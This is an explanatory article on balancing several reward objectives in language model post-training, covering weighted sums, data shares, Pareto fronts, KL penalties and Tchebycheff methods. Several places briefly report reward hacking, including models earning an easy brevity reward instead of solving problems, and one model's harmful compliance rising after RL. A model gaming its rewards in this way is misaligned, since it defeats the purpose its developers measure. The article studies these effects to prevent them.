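# Balancing many reward objectives in language model post-training: hand-set weights, Pareto fronts and methods that find the mixture

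## How several objectives enter one training run

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model knows a great deal, but it only continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant, and here developers want many things at once: the model should chat well, reason, follow instructions, write working code and refuse harmful requests. Each of these is an objective, and a reward, a number that scores the model's responses, measures each one. Balancing them is a problem in multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices among options that have more than one score. The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a coefficient, or weight, that somebody picks by hand.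 (Engineers also say "weights" for the numbers inside the network. The less ambiguous word for those is parameters.)

### From demonstrations to rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by reinforcement learning (RL), as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes. In SFT, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Wang, Ramnath and colleagues write every post-training method as the same basic update, which raises or lowers each token's probability, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so every token of every demonstration counts equally and no response counts as bad.

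In RL, the model writes its own responses, a scorer assigns each a reward for its quality, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model here is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Rewards can come from a trained model or from a program that applies fixed rules. For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, developers train a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. In OpenAI's early version, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the reward model learned to give the higher-ranked response in each pair the higher score. This training uses only the difference between two scores, so the scale has no natural zero. For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Such rule-based rewards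 are harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only these rewards while it first taught its R1 model to reason, because it feared reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety in a final stage.

A further guard against reward hacking is the KL penalty. With it, training maximises

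E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and it grows very large if the policy favours text that the reference considers almost impossible. The coefficient β is itself a weight, which sets all the rewards against staying close to the starting point. Many recent recipes drop the term. JetBrains set β to zero for its coding model Mellum 2, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), and NVIDIA did the same in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

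The most common RL method for these runs is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, often 16. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward; the original method also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO compares rewards only between responses to the same prompt, so it never compares an essay's reward with that of a piece of code.

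### Where the weights enter

The most visible place is the reward for a single response. Developers score the response in several ways and add the results, a weighted sum or linear scalarisation:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the required layout, for a total of 0, 1 or 2. It sets no explicit weights, but adding the two rewards weights them equally, so a wrong answer in the right layout earns as much as a right answer in the wrong layout. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses unequal sizes, ±1 for correctness, ±0.3 for format and ±0.1 for length, plus a separately weighted reward for consistency. Correctness can change the total by 2, while format and length together can change it by only 0.8, so before the consistency reward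 is added, a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one. Rewards can also be multiplied. JetBrains found that the version of Mellum 2 meant to answer briefly had started thinking aloud, so it reduced the reward for correct answers according to how often they contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". Late in training, the average maths response contained 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

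Most training runs do not score every response on every objective, however. A maths prompt goes to a maths checker and a coding prompt to a test suite; in JetBrains's system each prompt carries a label that routes the response to the right scorer. The run as a whole then maximises

p₁ · E[R₁] + p₂ · E[R₂] + …

where R₁ is the reward for the first task and p₁ is its task share, the fraction of training prompts that come from it. The share sits exactly where a weight would. Doubling the share of coding prompts has the same effect on the average update as doubling a weight on coding, whether or not anybody thinks of the data mixture as a statement of priorities.

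Developers set these shares by hand too. *MOPD* (2026) describes a mixed run with 35% maths, 35% instruction following and 30% software engineering in every batch. For the reasoning version of Mellum 2, JetBrains used 28% maths, 22% code, 21% instruction following, 13% logic puzzles and similar reasoning, 12% tool use and 4% knowledge questions. It kept the share of knowledge questions low because too many multiple-choice questions had hurt instruction following. In one stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2, 55% of the data was multiple-choice questions, but NVIDIA saw no damage and the model's instruction-following score rose. These results do not contradict each other, because the Nemotron stage lasted only about 70 steps and came straight after a stage devoted to instruction following, but they make it hard to say what a good share is in general. The mixtures are also getting wider. *Nemotron 3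 Ultra* (2026) lists about fifteen kinds of task in a single RL stage, from terminal use to safety.

Weights can also multiply each task's loss (the quantity that training minimises) or its gradient (the direction in which the loss would move the parameters). For example, Wang and colleagues describe a hybrid method whose loss is w₁ times an RL loss plus w₂ times an SFT loss. It uses only the RL loss (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) on prompts where the model succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts, and only the SFT loss (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) on the rest.

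More often, the weight is implicit in how the loss is averaged. If one conversation has 9,900 output tokens and another has 100, averaging over all tokens gives the long conversation 99% of the weight in the loss. Averaging within each conversation first, and then across the two, gives each half. NVIDIA encountered this problem with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), when a single stage of SFT left the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. It fixed this by training first with the token average, which taught strong reasoning, and then with the per-conversation average, which restored performance on the short-output tasks. The RL loss for Mellum 2 also weights every token equally, so a domain with long answers can make up more of the loss than its share of prompts.

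### Comparing models on more than one score

Suppose a developer has trained four models and scored each from 0 to 100 on chat and on coding. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Chat | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 50 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores higher on both objectives, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to use D. A, B and C are each Pareto optimal, meaning that no available model dominates them. Their scores, (90, 30), (70, 60) and (40, 80), make up the Pareto front. The front depends on which models are available, so if the developer had never trained B, D would be on it.

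The front leaves the choice among its members open. A weighted sum closes it. With equal weights B comes first; with 0.8 on chat and 0.2 on coding, A does. (Whether some set of weights can pick out every point on a front depends on the front's shape.)

Researchers who compare training methods often need to summarize a whole front in one number. They commonly use hypervolume, the size of the region that the front dominates, measured from a reference point they choose. With two objectives, this is the area covered by the rectangles drawn from the reference point to each model. If the reference point is (0, 0), C's rectangle covers 40 × 80 = 3,200. B adds the strip from 40 to 70 on the chat axis, which is 30 × 60 = 1,800, and A adds 20 × 30 = 600, for a total of 5,600. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. A larger hypervolume means that the front reaches further out, covers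 its range with fewer gaps, or both. It also depends on the reference point. If that point had a coding score of 30, A would add nothing, even though it has the best chat score of the four models.

### Conflict on one prompt, interference between tasks

Among the models on the front in the table, those that are better at chat are worse at coding. Two quite different causes are possible, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible.

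A same-prompt conflict exists when two rewards rank different responses highest for the same prompt. Suppose a user asks how a mortgage works, and one reward is higher for brief answers while the other is higher for thorough ones. A sixty-word answer scores well on the first and badly on the second, and a six-hundred-word answer does the opposite. A better model may write a better answer at either length, but it still has to trade brevity against thoroughness. Two rewards on one response don't always conflict. For example, a correct answer in the required layout can earn full reward for both correctness and format.

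Task interference occurs when training a model on one task makes it worse at another task with different prompts. For example, training on coding prompts changes parameters that the model also uses for chat, so its chat answers can get worse even though no reward favoured worse answers.

When both rewards apply to the same prompt, the best response maximises w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y), and if the rewards conflict, changing the weights can change which response is best. With separate prompts, the run maximises p₁ · E[R₁] + p₂ · E[R₂], and each prompt appears in only one of the two terms. A policy that could set its response to each prompt independently would maximise both terms at once, so the shares p₁ and p₂ would not affect the optimum as long as neither was zero. This remains true with a KL penalty, which also applies prompt by prompt.

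Real networks lack that independence. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a toy example in which two prompts look alike to the model but have opposite correct answers, so an update that helps one hurts the other.

Researchers disagree about how much interference occurs in practice. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one task at a time. SFT on science cut its accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 10%, while RL on science left it at 31%. On average, scores on the untrained tasks fell 5.1 points after SFT and rose 2.3 points after RL. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) likewise found little interference among five RL tasks, and found that training on one task sometimes improved another. RL on maths alone raised the score on a science benchmark from 43% to 58%, a larger gain than RL on science produced.

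Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found much more interference between maths and open-ended chat. A model that learned maths first and chat second scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a chat-only model. Mixing the prompts did not solve the problem, since even a model trained on a mixture with 90% maths did worse on maths than a maths-only model. The tasks themselves may explain the difference. Maths, science and code all reward careful reasoning towards an answer that a program can check, whereas chat in this study relied on a learned reward model and pushed the policy towards more varied output, while maths pushed it towards less varied output. Interference is also hard to detect. A common test checks whether two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, but in *One Step, One Lead* (2026), some of the nine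 trials out of 16 that met this condition still did substantial damage.

A model can get worse on an objective that has no share of the RL run, as Mellum 2 did on safety. Its six RL domains did not include safety, and with β at zero, no term in the training objective preserved its earlier refusals. On HarmBench, which tests compliance with harmful requests, its brief-answer version gave harmful responses 8.4% of the time after SFT and 23.1% after RL.

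Several developers have reduced interference without giving up an objective. Zhu and colleagues found that mixing all four tasks together in SFT, instead of training on them one after another, improved every task. NVIDIA reports in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) that RL on all tasks at once was more stable than separate stages, which had often degraded some abilities. Cai and colleagues left the tasks and rewards unchanged. Within each module of the network, they removed the part of each task's gradient that opposed the other's, and average scores over maths, chat and instruction following rose by more than four points on both models they tried. NVIDIA trained the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) on software engineering shortly before post-training, and its score on a test with million-token inputs fell from 79.9 to 33.5. A short extra stage of long-input training raised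 the score to 81.0.

Such repairs should be possible when the rewards apply to different prompts. Suppose a developer trains one model only for chat and another only for coding, and sends each prompt to the right one. Together the two models do as well on both rewards as the specialists do on their own, so any trade-off in a single model comes from fitting both skills into one network with limited size and training time. Sending prompts to different models doesn't resolve the mortgage question, because whichever model receives it must still give a short answer or a long one, and someone has to decide how much weight to give brevity.

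The same holds for helpfulness and harmlessness, where more is at stake. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Anthropic found that a reward model trained on only one of the two judged the other worse than chance, while a single reward model trained on both sets of comparisons learned both. The two objectives still conflicted, but the labels already reflected a choice between them, because Anthropic had collected the harmlessness comparisons on prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour and had asked those people to judge harm rather than helpfulness.

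## What a weighted sum of rewards can reach

A developer who finds a model too cautious or too wordy usually changes a weight and trains again. This works only if some set of weights leads to the model the developer wants, and whether one always exists depends on which policies are allowed. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that fixed weights provably miss parts of the Pareto front, so they change the weights during training. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Both results are correct, but they apply to different sets of policies. A weighted sum can miss points on the front if a policy must always give the same response to the same prompt, but it can reach all of them if the policy may choose at random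 and the network can represent any such choice. Language models choose at random, but their networks are finite, so the result from Qiu, Zhang and colleagues holds for them only approximately.

### Sliding a line towards the front

With two rewards, every policy is a point on a chart, with its average first reward on the horizontal axis and its average second reward on the vertical axis. Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights. If the line starts beyond every achievable policy and slides inwards without turning, the first point it touches has the highest weighted sum. Mathematicians call the line in that position a supporting line, or a supporting hyperplane when there are more than two rewards. Changing the weights tilts the line, so it can touch a different point. If the Pareto front bulges outwards everywhere, each point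 on it can be reached with some choice of weights. If the front has a dent, the line touches the rim first at every tilt, so no choice of weights reaches the points inside the dent.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, whose scores on two rewards are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). Neither A nor B dominates C, because each scores 0 on one of the rewards. A policy that must always give the same response therefore has three Pareto-optimal choices. If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. Since either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, no weight makes C the best response.

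Lu, Wang and colleagues rely on this geometry, and Qiu and colleagues agree that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal choices when policies are deterministic (they never choose at random). Weighted sums can also miss them when the objectives are the losses of an ordinary network, which makes one fixed prediction for each input. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) built a synthetic problem with a dented front. One hundred runs of a weighted sum with random weights failed to cover the front, while ten runs of their own method, each confined to a different region of the chart, spread along it.

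### Policies that choose at random

A language model samples its responses, so it can give A half the time and B half the time. Its average rewards are then (0.5, 0.5), which are both higher than C's. C is therefore no longer Pareto optimal when the policy can mix responses, and nothing is lost when maximizing a weighted sum doesn't select it.

This holds for any set of responses to one prompt. A policy's average rewards are the average of the response points, each counted according to its probability. As the probabilities vary, these averages fill the region between the points, which in the example is the triangle with corners A, B and C. The region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on its front therefore has a supporting line, and the slope of that line gives the weights that reach the point.

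Convexity is less obvious in longer tasks, where an early choice affects which choices come up later. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of achievable average rewards is still convex for policies whose random choices depend only on the current state. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets had irregular shapes and that weighted sums missed parts of them. One proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and average rewards are a linear function of them, so the set of achievable averages is also convex. Qiu and colleagues showed that this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Text generation can be described in the same way, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next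 token as the action. *Panacea* (2024) proves a corresponding result for language models, assuming that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses.

A language model's parameters affect its average rewards in a highly non-linear way. Lu, Wang and colleagues give this as a further reason to expect dents in the front, but the non-linearity does not cause them. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and B otherwise. The probability is a curved function of θ, yet the achievable averages still form the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The shape of the front depends on which averages the model can achieve. A complicated relation between parameters and rewards may make good averages hard to find, but that is a training problem that a different way of combining the rewards would also face.

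Averages can also hide differences between individual responses that matter to the developer. The even mix of A and B never produces a response that scores 0.5 on both rewards. If the rewards measured helpfulness and harmlessness, half the responses would be helpful but harmful and the other half harmless but unhelpful, whereas C would be moderately good on both every time. A developer could reasonably prefer C, but no weights on the two average rewards will express that preference. The developer has to change the reward for each response, for example by using the lower of its two rewards, which gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 0.4.

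### Why most weights lead to a corner

Even when the weights can reach the whole front, they may give little control over where on it the policy ends up. Suppose A and B are the only responses and there is no KL penalty. The best policy always gives A if the weight on the first reward is above 0.5, and always gives B if it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mix of A and B is optimal, so setting the weight can't select a particular mix.

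In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026), the Pareto front lies on the boundary of a polytope. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and each edge mixes two deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost every set of weights leads to a corner. To reach an edge, the weights must match its slope exactly, and the slightest error leads to a corner at one end. They argue that weighted sums had found so few distinct trade-offs in practice for this reason and because most RL algorithms tend to settle on deterministic policies.

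Training on many prompts makes the jumps smaller, because the trade-off between the rewards differs from prompt to prompt. On one prompt, switching from B to A might add 1 to the first reward and take 1 from the second, which raises the weighted sum once the weight on the first reward passes 0.5. On another, the switch might add only 0.5 and still take away 1, so the weight has to pass 0.67. As the weight rises, the model switches to A on one prompt after another, and the average over thousands of prompts moves in small steps. Averaging over prompts also shrinks the dents, since a model that always gives A on half of its prompts and always gives B on the other half averages (0.5, 0.5) without choosing at random.

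Lu, Herman and Yu address this by adding a term that rewards randomness, such as the entropy of the policy's choices. This rounds off the flat sides, so each set of weights has one best point, and a small change in the weights moves that point only a little. On simulated robots, their algorithm trained faster and more steadily than earlier methods based on weighted sums. On a one-legged hopping robot, stronger settings of the term made training more stable, but the strongest of the four they tried lowered the final performance. In language model training, the KL penalty has a similar effect.

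### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, it is possible to write down exactly what a weighted sum with a KL penalty leads to. Let r_w(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) be the weighted reward of response y. The policy that maximises the average weighted reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_w(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To derive it, set the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. The best policy thus starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, give this formula and also treat tasks with many steps. If each objective includes the penalty, every set of weights has exactly one best policy, and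 the weights together cover the whole front.

A simpler version of the example leaves out C and has a reference model that gives A and B equally often. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.6 on the first reward, A's weighted reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. The difference is twice β, so the best policy's odds of giving A over B are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and it gives A 88% of the time. The table shows how often it gives A at other weights and penalties.

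| Weight on the first reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1.00 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, every mix from 10% A to 90% A comes from a weight between 0.39 and 0.61, and changing the weight outside that range barely changes the policy. With β = 1, the policy changes gradually with the weight, but even putting all the weight on the first reward produces A only 73% of the time, because the penalty holds the policy near the reference. With β = 0.01, the policy switches almost abruptly from B to A as the weight rises. The mix also depends on the reference. If the reference favoured B by nine to one, a weight of 0.6 with β = 0.1 would produce A only 45% of the time.

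The size of the rewards affects the best policy as much as the weights do. If β stays at 0.1 and the weight at 0.5, but the first reward is doubled so that A scores 2 on it, A's weighted reward becomes 1 while B's stays at 0.5. The difference is five times β, so the best policy now gives A 99.3% of the time, even though the two rewards are still weighted equally.

Jiang and colleagues derived how fast the policy's position on the front changes as the weight changes. For a single prompt, the speed is inversely proportional to β and rises with the variance, across the policy's responses, of the difference between the two rewards. In the example with β = 0.1, the position moves about thirteen times as fast at a weight of 0.5 as at 0.7. They also observed uneven movement in a real language model. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for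 the quality of the summary and another for its factual accuracy. Evenly spaced weights produced unevenly spaced results, and the largest gap between neighbouring points was about six times the smallest. (Their method for spacing the weights aims to even out these gaps.)

A wrong choice of weights also does more harm when β is small. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the responses that are best under its training weights and scores worse under any weights that favour a different response. In the example, a policy trained with β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.7 on the first reward gives B only 2% of the time. For a user whose weights are 0.3 on the first reward and 0.7 on the second, this policy's weighted reward averages 0.31, while always giving B would score 0.7.

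When β is zero, as in many recent runs, nothing in the objective keeps the policy out of a corner. The policy moves toward the same corner even if the size of each update is limited. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes updates with the same exponential form, but with the current policy as the reference instead of a fixed one. With a temperature of 0.1 in place of β and a weight of 0.6, one full update takes the example from 50% A to 88%. Each further update multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, so after three updates the policy gives A 99.8% of the time. Real runs usually stop before they reach a corner, so the final mix depends partly on how long training lasts.

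### Networks that cannot represent every mix

The proofs that weighted sums cover the front assume that the policy can choose its probabilities freely in every state. A network with limited capacity may not have that freedom, and its achievable set can then have dents. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens in a very simple network trained with squared error. A linear layer maps each input to a few hidden units shared by all tasks, and each task has its own linear output layer that turns those units into a prediction.

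If there are at least as many hidden units as tasks, the network can make the best possible linear prediction for every task at once. The front is then a single point, which a weighted sum with any positive weights can reach. With fewer units than tasks, improving one task can make another worse. With only one hidden unit, the predictions for all tasks depend on the same number, although each output layer may flip its sign. Hu and colleagues proved that the achievable set in this case consists of several curved surfaces, four of them when there are three tasks. Where the surfaces meet, they can form a valley, and a solution that serves all the tasks fairly well may lie at the bottom. That solution can be Pareto optimal even though no weighted sum can reach it.

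With one hidden unit, weighted sums cover the whole front only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. With three tasks whose correlations are all non-zero, this is impossible when one or all three are negative. If the best predictions point in random directions, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows. Hu and colleagues found a similar condition for networks with one fewer hidden unit than tasks, but they did not analyse the sizes in between.

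They also tested the result on real data by predicting three of the forces that move a robot from its positions, velocities and accelerations. They trained networks with one hidden unit, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well, and a large region in the middle of the front stayed empty. Two methods that use the tasks' gradients to adjust the balance during training found solutions in that region.

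Choosing between models at random also fixes this. Suppose a developer trains two networks and, for each input, uses the first with probability t and the second otherwise. The average loss on every task is then t times the first network's loss plus (1 − t) times the second's, so allowing such mixtures makes the front convex. This limits how much a weighted sum can lose on any problem, because if no weights pick a point, some random mixture of points that weights do pick beats it on every objective on average. However, the developer must keep several models running, and users get different behaviour by chance.

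It is uncertain how far this result applies to language models. Hu and colleagues studied linear networks in which every input has a correct answer for every task, whereas a post-training run mostly sends different prompts to different tasks. Their networks also make one fixed prediction per input, while a language model produces a probability distribution, so it can mix two styles of answer by choosing one in its first few words and continuing in it. The linear result does not show whether a model with billions of parameters has enough capacity to do this well on all its prompts. Such a model could have dents in its Pareto front, but the linear analysis does not establish how large they would be or whether they would matter.

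Experiments so far give little evidence that dents are the main problem. According to *AutoScale* (2025), large comparisons in multi-task learning have repeatedly found that well-chosen fixed weights do as well as specialised methods or better, and the main difficulty is finding those weights with little compute. Hu and colleagues accept these findings but say that existing theory does not explain them. Lu, Wang and colleagues beat fixed weights when training language models on maths problems, but they tested only three sets of fixed weights, so others might have matched their method. Their method also needed fewer training steps, so part of its advantage may come from approaching the front faster.

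### Minimising the worst shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarisation combines the objectives in a way that can reach the bottom of a dent. Start with an ideal point z, whose coordinates are the best score achievable on each objective separately, or slightly more. No policy usually achieves all of these at once. The method then chooses the policy that minimises

max over i of λᵢ · (zᵢ − Jᵢ(π))

where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's average score on objective i and λᵢ is that objective's weight. In a weighted sum, a large gain on one objective can make up for a large loss on another. Here only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

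With the ideal point (1, 1) and equal weights, A and B each fall short by 1 on one objective, while C falls short by 0.6 on both. If the policy must always give the same response, the method picks C, which no weighted sum could pick. If the policy can mix responses, the method picks an even mix of A and B, which falls short by only 0.5 on each objective.

When policies can mix freely, Tchebycheff scalarisation reaches no Pareto-optimal averages that a weighted sum cannot, but it adds control over the mixture. If the policy gives A with probability p, its weighted shortfalls are λ(1 − p) and (1 − λ)p, where λ is the weight on the first reward. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = λ. A weight of 0.7 therefore gives A 70% of the time, whereas a weighted sum without a KL penalty gives it every time. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation for this control.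 However, because the method ignores everything except the largest weighted shortfall, some weights can leave a Pareto-optimal policy tied with one that is worse on a single objective.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how to make the lowest average reward as high as possible. A policy that does this also maximises a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to make the best achievable sum as small as possible. In the example, the best achievable sum is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is smallest at w = 0.5. However, every mix of A and B ties at that weight, so the weight alone does not identify the even mix. Finding the even mix also requires balancing the two responses or adding a penalty that breaks the tie.

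Training with the Tchebycheff formula is harder than training with a sum. At any moment the gradient comes only from the objective with the largest shortfall, and it can change abruptly when another objective takes its place. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use a smooth version for robots, which replaces the maximum with

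μ · log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)/μ)

When the smoothing parameter μ is small, the smooth version is close to the true maximum. When μ is large, all the objectives contribute to the gradient and the method behaves like a weighted sum. The method adjusts μ during training and smooths more when the objectives' gradients conflict. It also needs an ideal point, the best score a model could reach on each objective, which nobody knows in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the user's preferences as an input, uses a running estimate instead. The smooth version was the most robust of the methods tested there on fronts with deep dents.

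With this formula, the effect of the weights still depends on the scale of the rewards. If the first reward doubles, the ideal point becomes (2, 1), and equal weights produce A 67% of the time instead of 50%.

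## Why weights chosen by hand do not carry over

In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues at IBM trained four language models to use software tools such as calendars and bank accounts. They scored each response with five rewards and added them up:

R = 0.5 · validity + 0.5 · coverage + 0.15 · efficiency + 0.2 · tool names + 0.1 · argument values

Validity measures whether the model's tool calls are well formed and run without error, and coverage measures whether they complete the required steps in the right order. Efficiency penalises unnecessary calls, so it is zero or negative. The last two terms reward the model for choosing the right tools and filling in the right argument values. The researchers kept the last three weights small so that the model would still explore early in training. They settled on 0.1 for argument values because much higher or lower weights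 brought smaller gains.

The researchers used the same five weights for all four models and adjusted only the learning rate. The weights carried over in the sense that every model improved on all three benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. On BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests long sequences of tool calls, Qwen3-4B gained 10.2 points and Granite-4.1-8B gained 0.1. On τ²-bench, where the model serves a simulated customer, Granite gained 6.4 points and Qwen3-4B gained 3.6. It is unclear whether other weights would have suited Granite better, because the researchers removed parts of the reward only on Qwen3-4B. Removing the argument-value term raised that model's BFCL score by 1.6 points but lowered its τ²-bench score by 4.2, so the best weights depended on the benchmark even for a single model.

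Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta write in *The Perfect Blend* (2024) that developers often choose the weights for rewards and data by intuition, and that this "does not generalize". A direct test would tune weights in one setting, use them in another, and compare the results with those from weights tuned in the second setting. Such tests are rare, so the general claim rests mostly on indirect evidence about why weights might fail to carry over.

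### Rewards on different scales

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool-calling task in which the reward for correct calls ranges from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct format is 0 or 1. With equal weights, correctness can change the total by 6 and format by only 1. If a developer copies those weights to a system that scores correctness from 0 to 1, correctness can change the total by only a sixth as much as before.

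A reward's influence depends less on its full range than on how much it varies among responses to the same prompt, because GRPO compares only those responses. Suppose a helpfulness score varies by 2 points among responses to open-ended questions but by 0.2 among responses to factual ones, while a brevity score varies by 1 point on both. With equal weights, helpfulness has twice as much influence as brevity on the open-ended questions but a fifth as much on the factual ones. A new dataset can therefore change the balance even if the developer keeps the same reward models and weights.

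*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that only the order of a learned reward model's scores is reliable. A gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality for one pair of responses and be meaningless for another, so no fixed weight can correct for the inconsistency.

Giving every reward the same range does not determine the right weights either. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes a model that answers questions in other languages using English documents. All three of its rewards run from 0 to 1, and its developers started with equal weights. They then halved the weight on answering in the right language, to stop that reward from dominating early training and leading the model to neglect the documents.

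The effect of a reward's scale on a weighted sum is easy to calculate, but it is harder to tell how often scale alone makes a set of weights fail in practice, because a new reward model usually changes both what the reward measures and the size of its scores.

### An easy reward and a hard one

Unequal difficulty has stronger experimental support. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on competition maths problems for 500 steps. A response earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length, using both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them. They tested the trained models on five maths benchmarks, including MATH and the harder AIME.

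| Method | Length weight | Too long, MATH | Too long, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Too long, all five | Accuracy, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 26.0% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 54.2% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | 1.0 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.9% | 68.3% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.0% | 67.8% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.9% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 68.8% |
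| GDPO | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| GDPO | 0.75 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 53.8% | 0.5% | 68.6% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 54.7% | 1.6% | 69.3% |

Halving the length weight barely changed the share of overlong answers. On AIME, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 even reduced that share slightly with both methods, although a weaker length reward should have raised it. These decreases are too small to mean much on their own, because AIME has 30 problems and the researchers sampled 16 responses to each, so a single response accounts for 0.2 points. The lack of any large change matters more. The share on AIME clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and it still stayed below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. The weight had some effect on accuracy, which rose on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO as the length weight fell, though it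 remained below its starting level.

The likely reason is that the length reward was so easy to earn. A smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained with equal weights earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. Once every response in a group is short enough, the length reward has no effect on the update, whatever its weight. Many different weights can therefore lead to much the same policy, as they do when a weighted sum has its optimum at a corner. (The weight has more control if only correct answers can earn the length reward.)

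The point at which the easy reward takes over depends on how often the model succeeds at the hard one. A simplified model in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), by Li, Woo and colleagues, makes this precise. Suppose that a quick guess always earns the brevity reward but is never correct, while careful reasoning is never brief but is correct with probability ρ. If correctness has weight w_c and brevity has weight w_b, a guess earns w_b and reasoning earns ρ · w_c on average. Reasoning therefore earns more only if

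ρ > w_b / w_c

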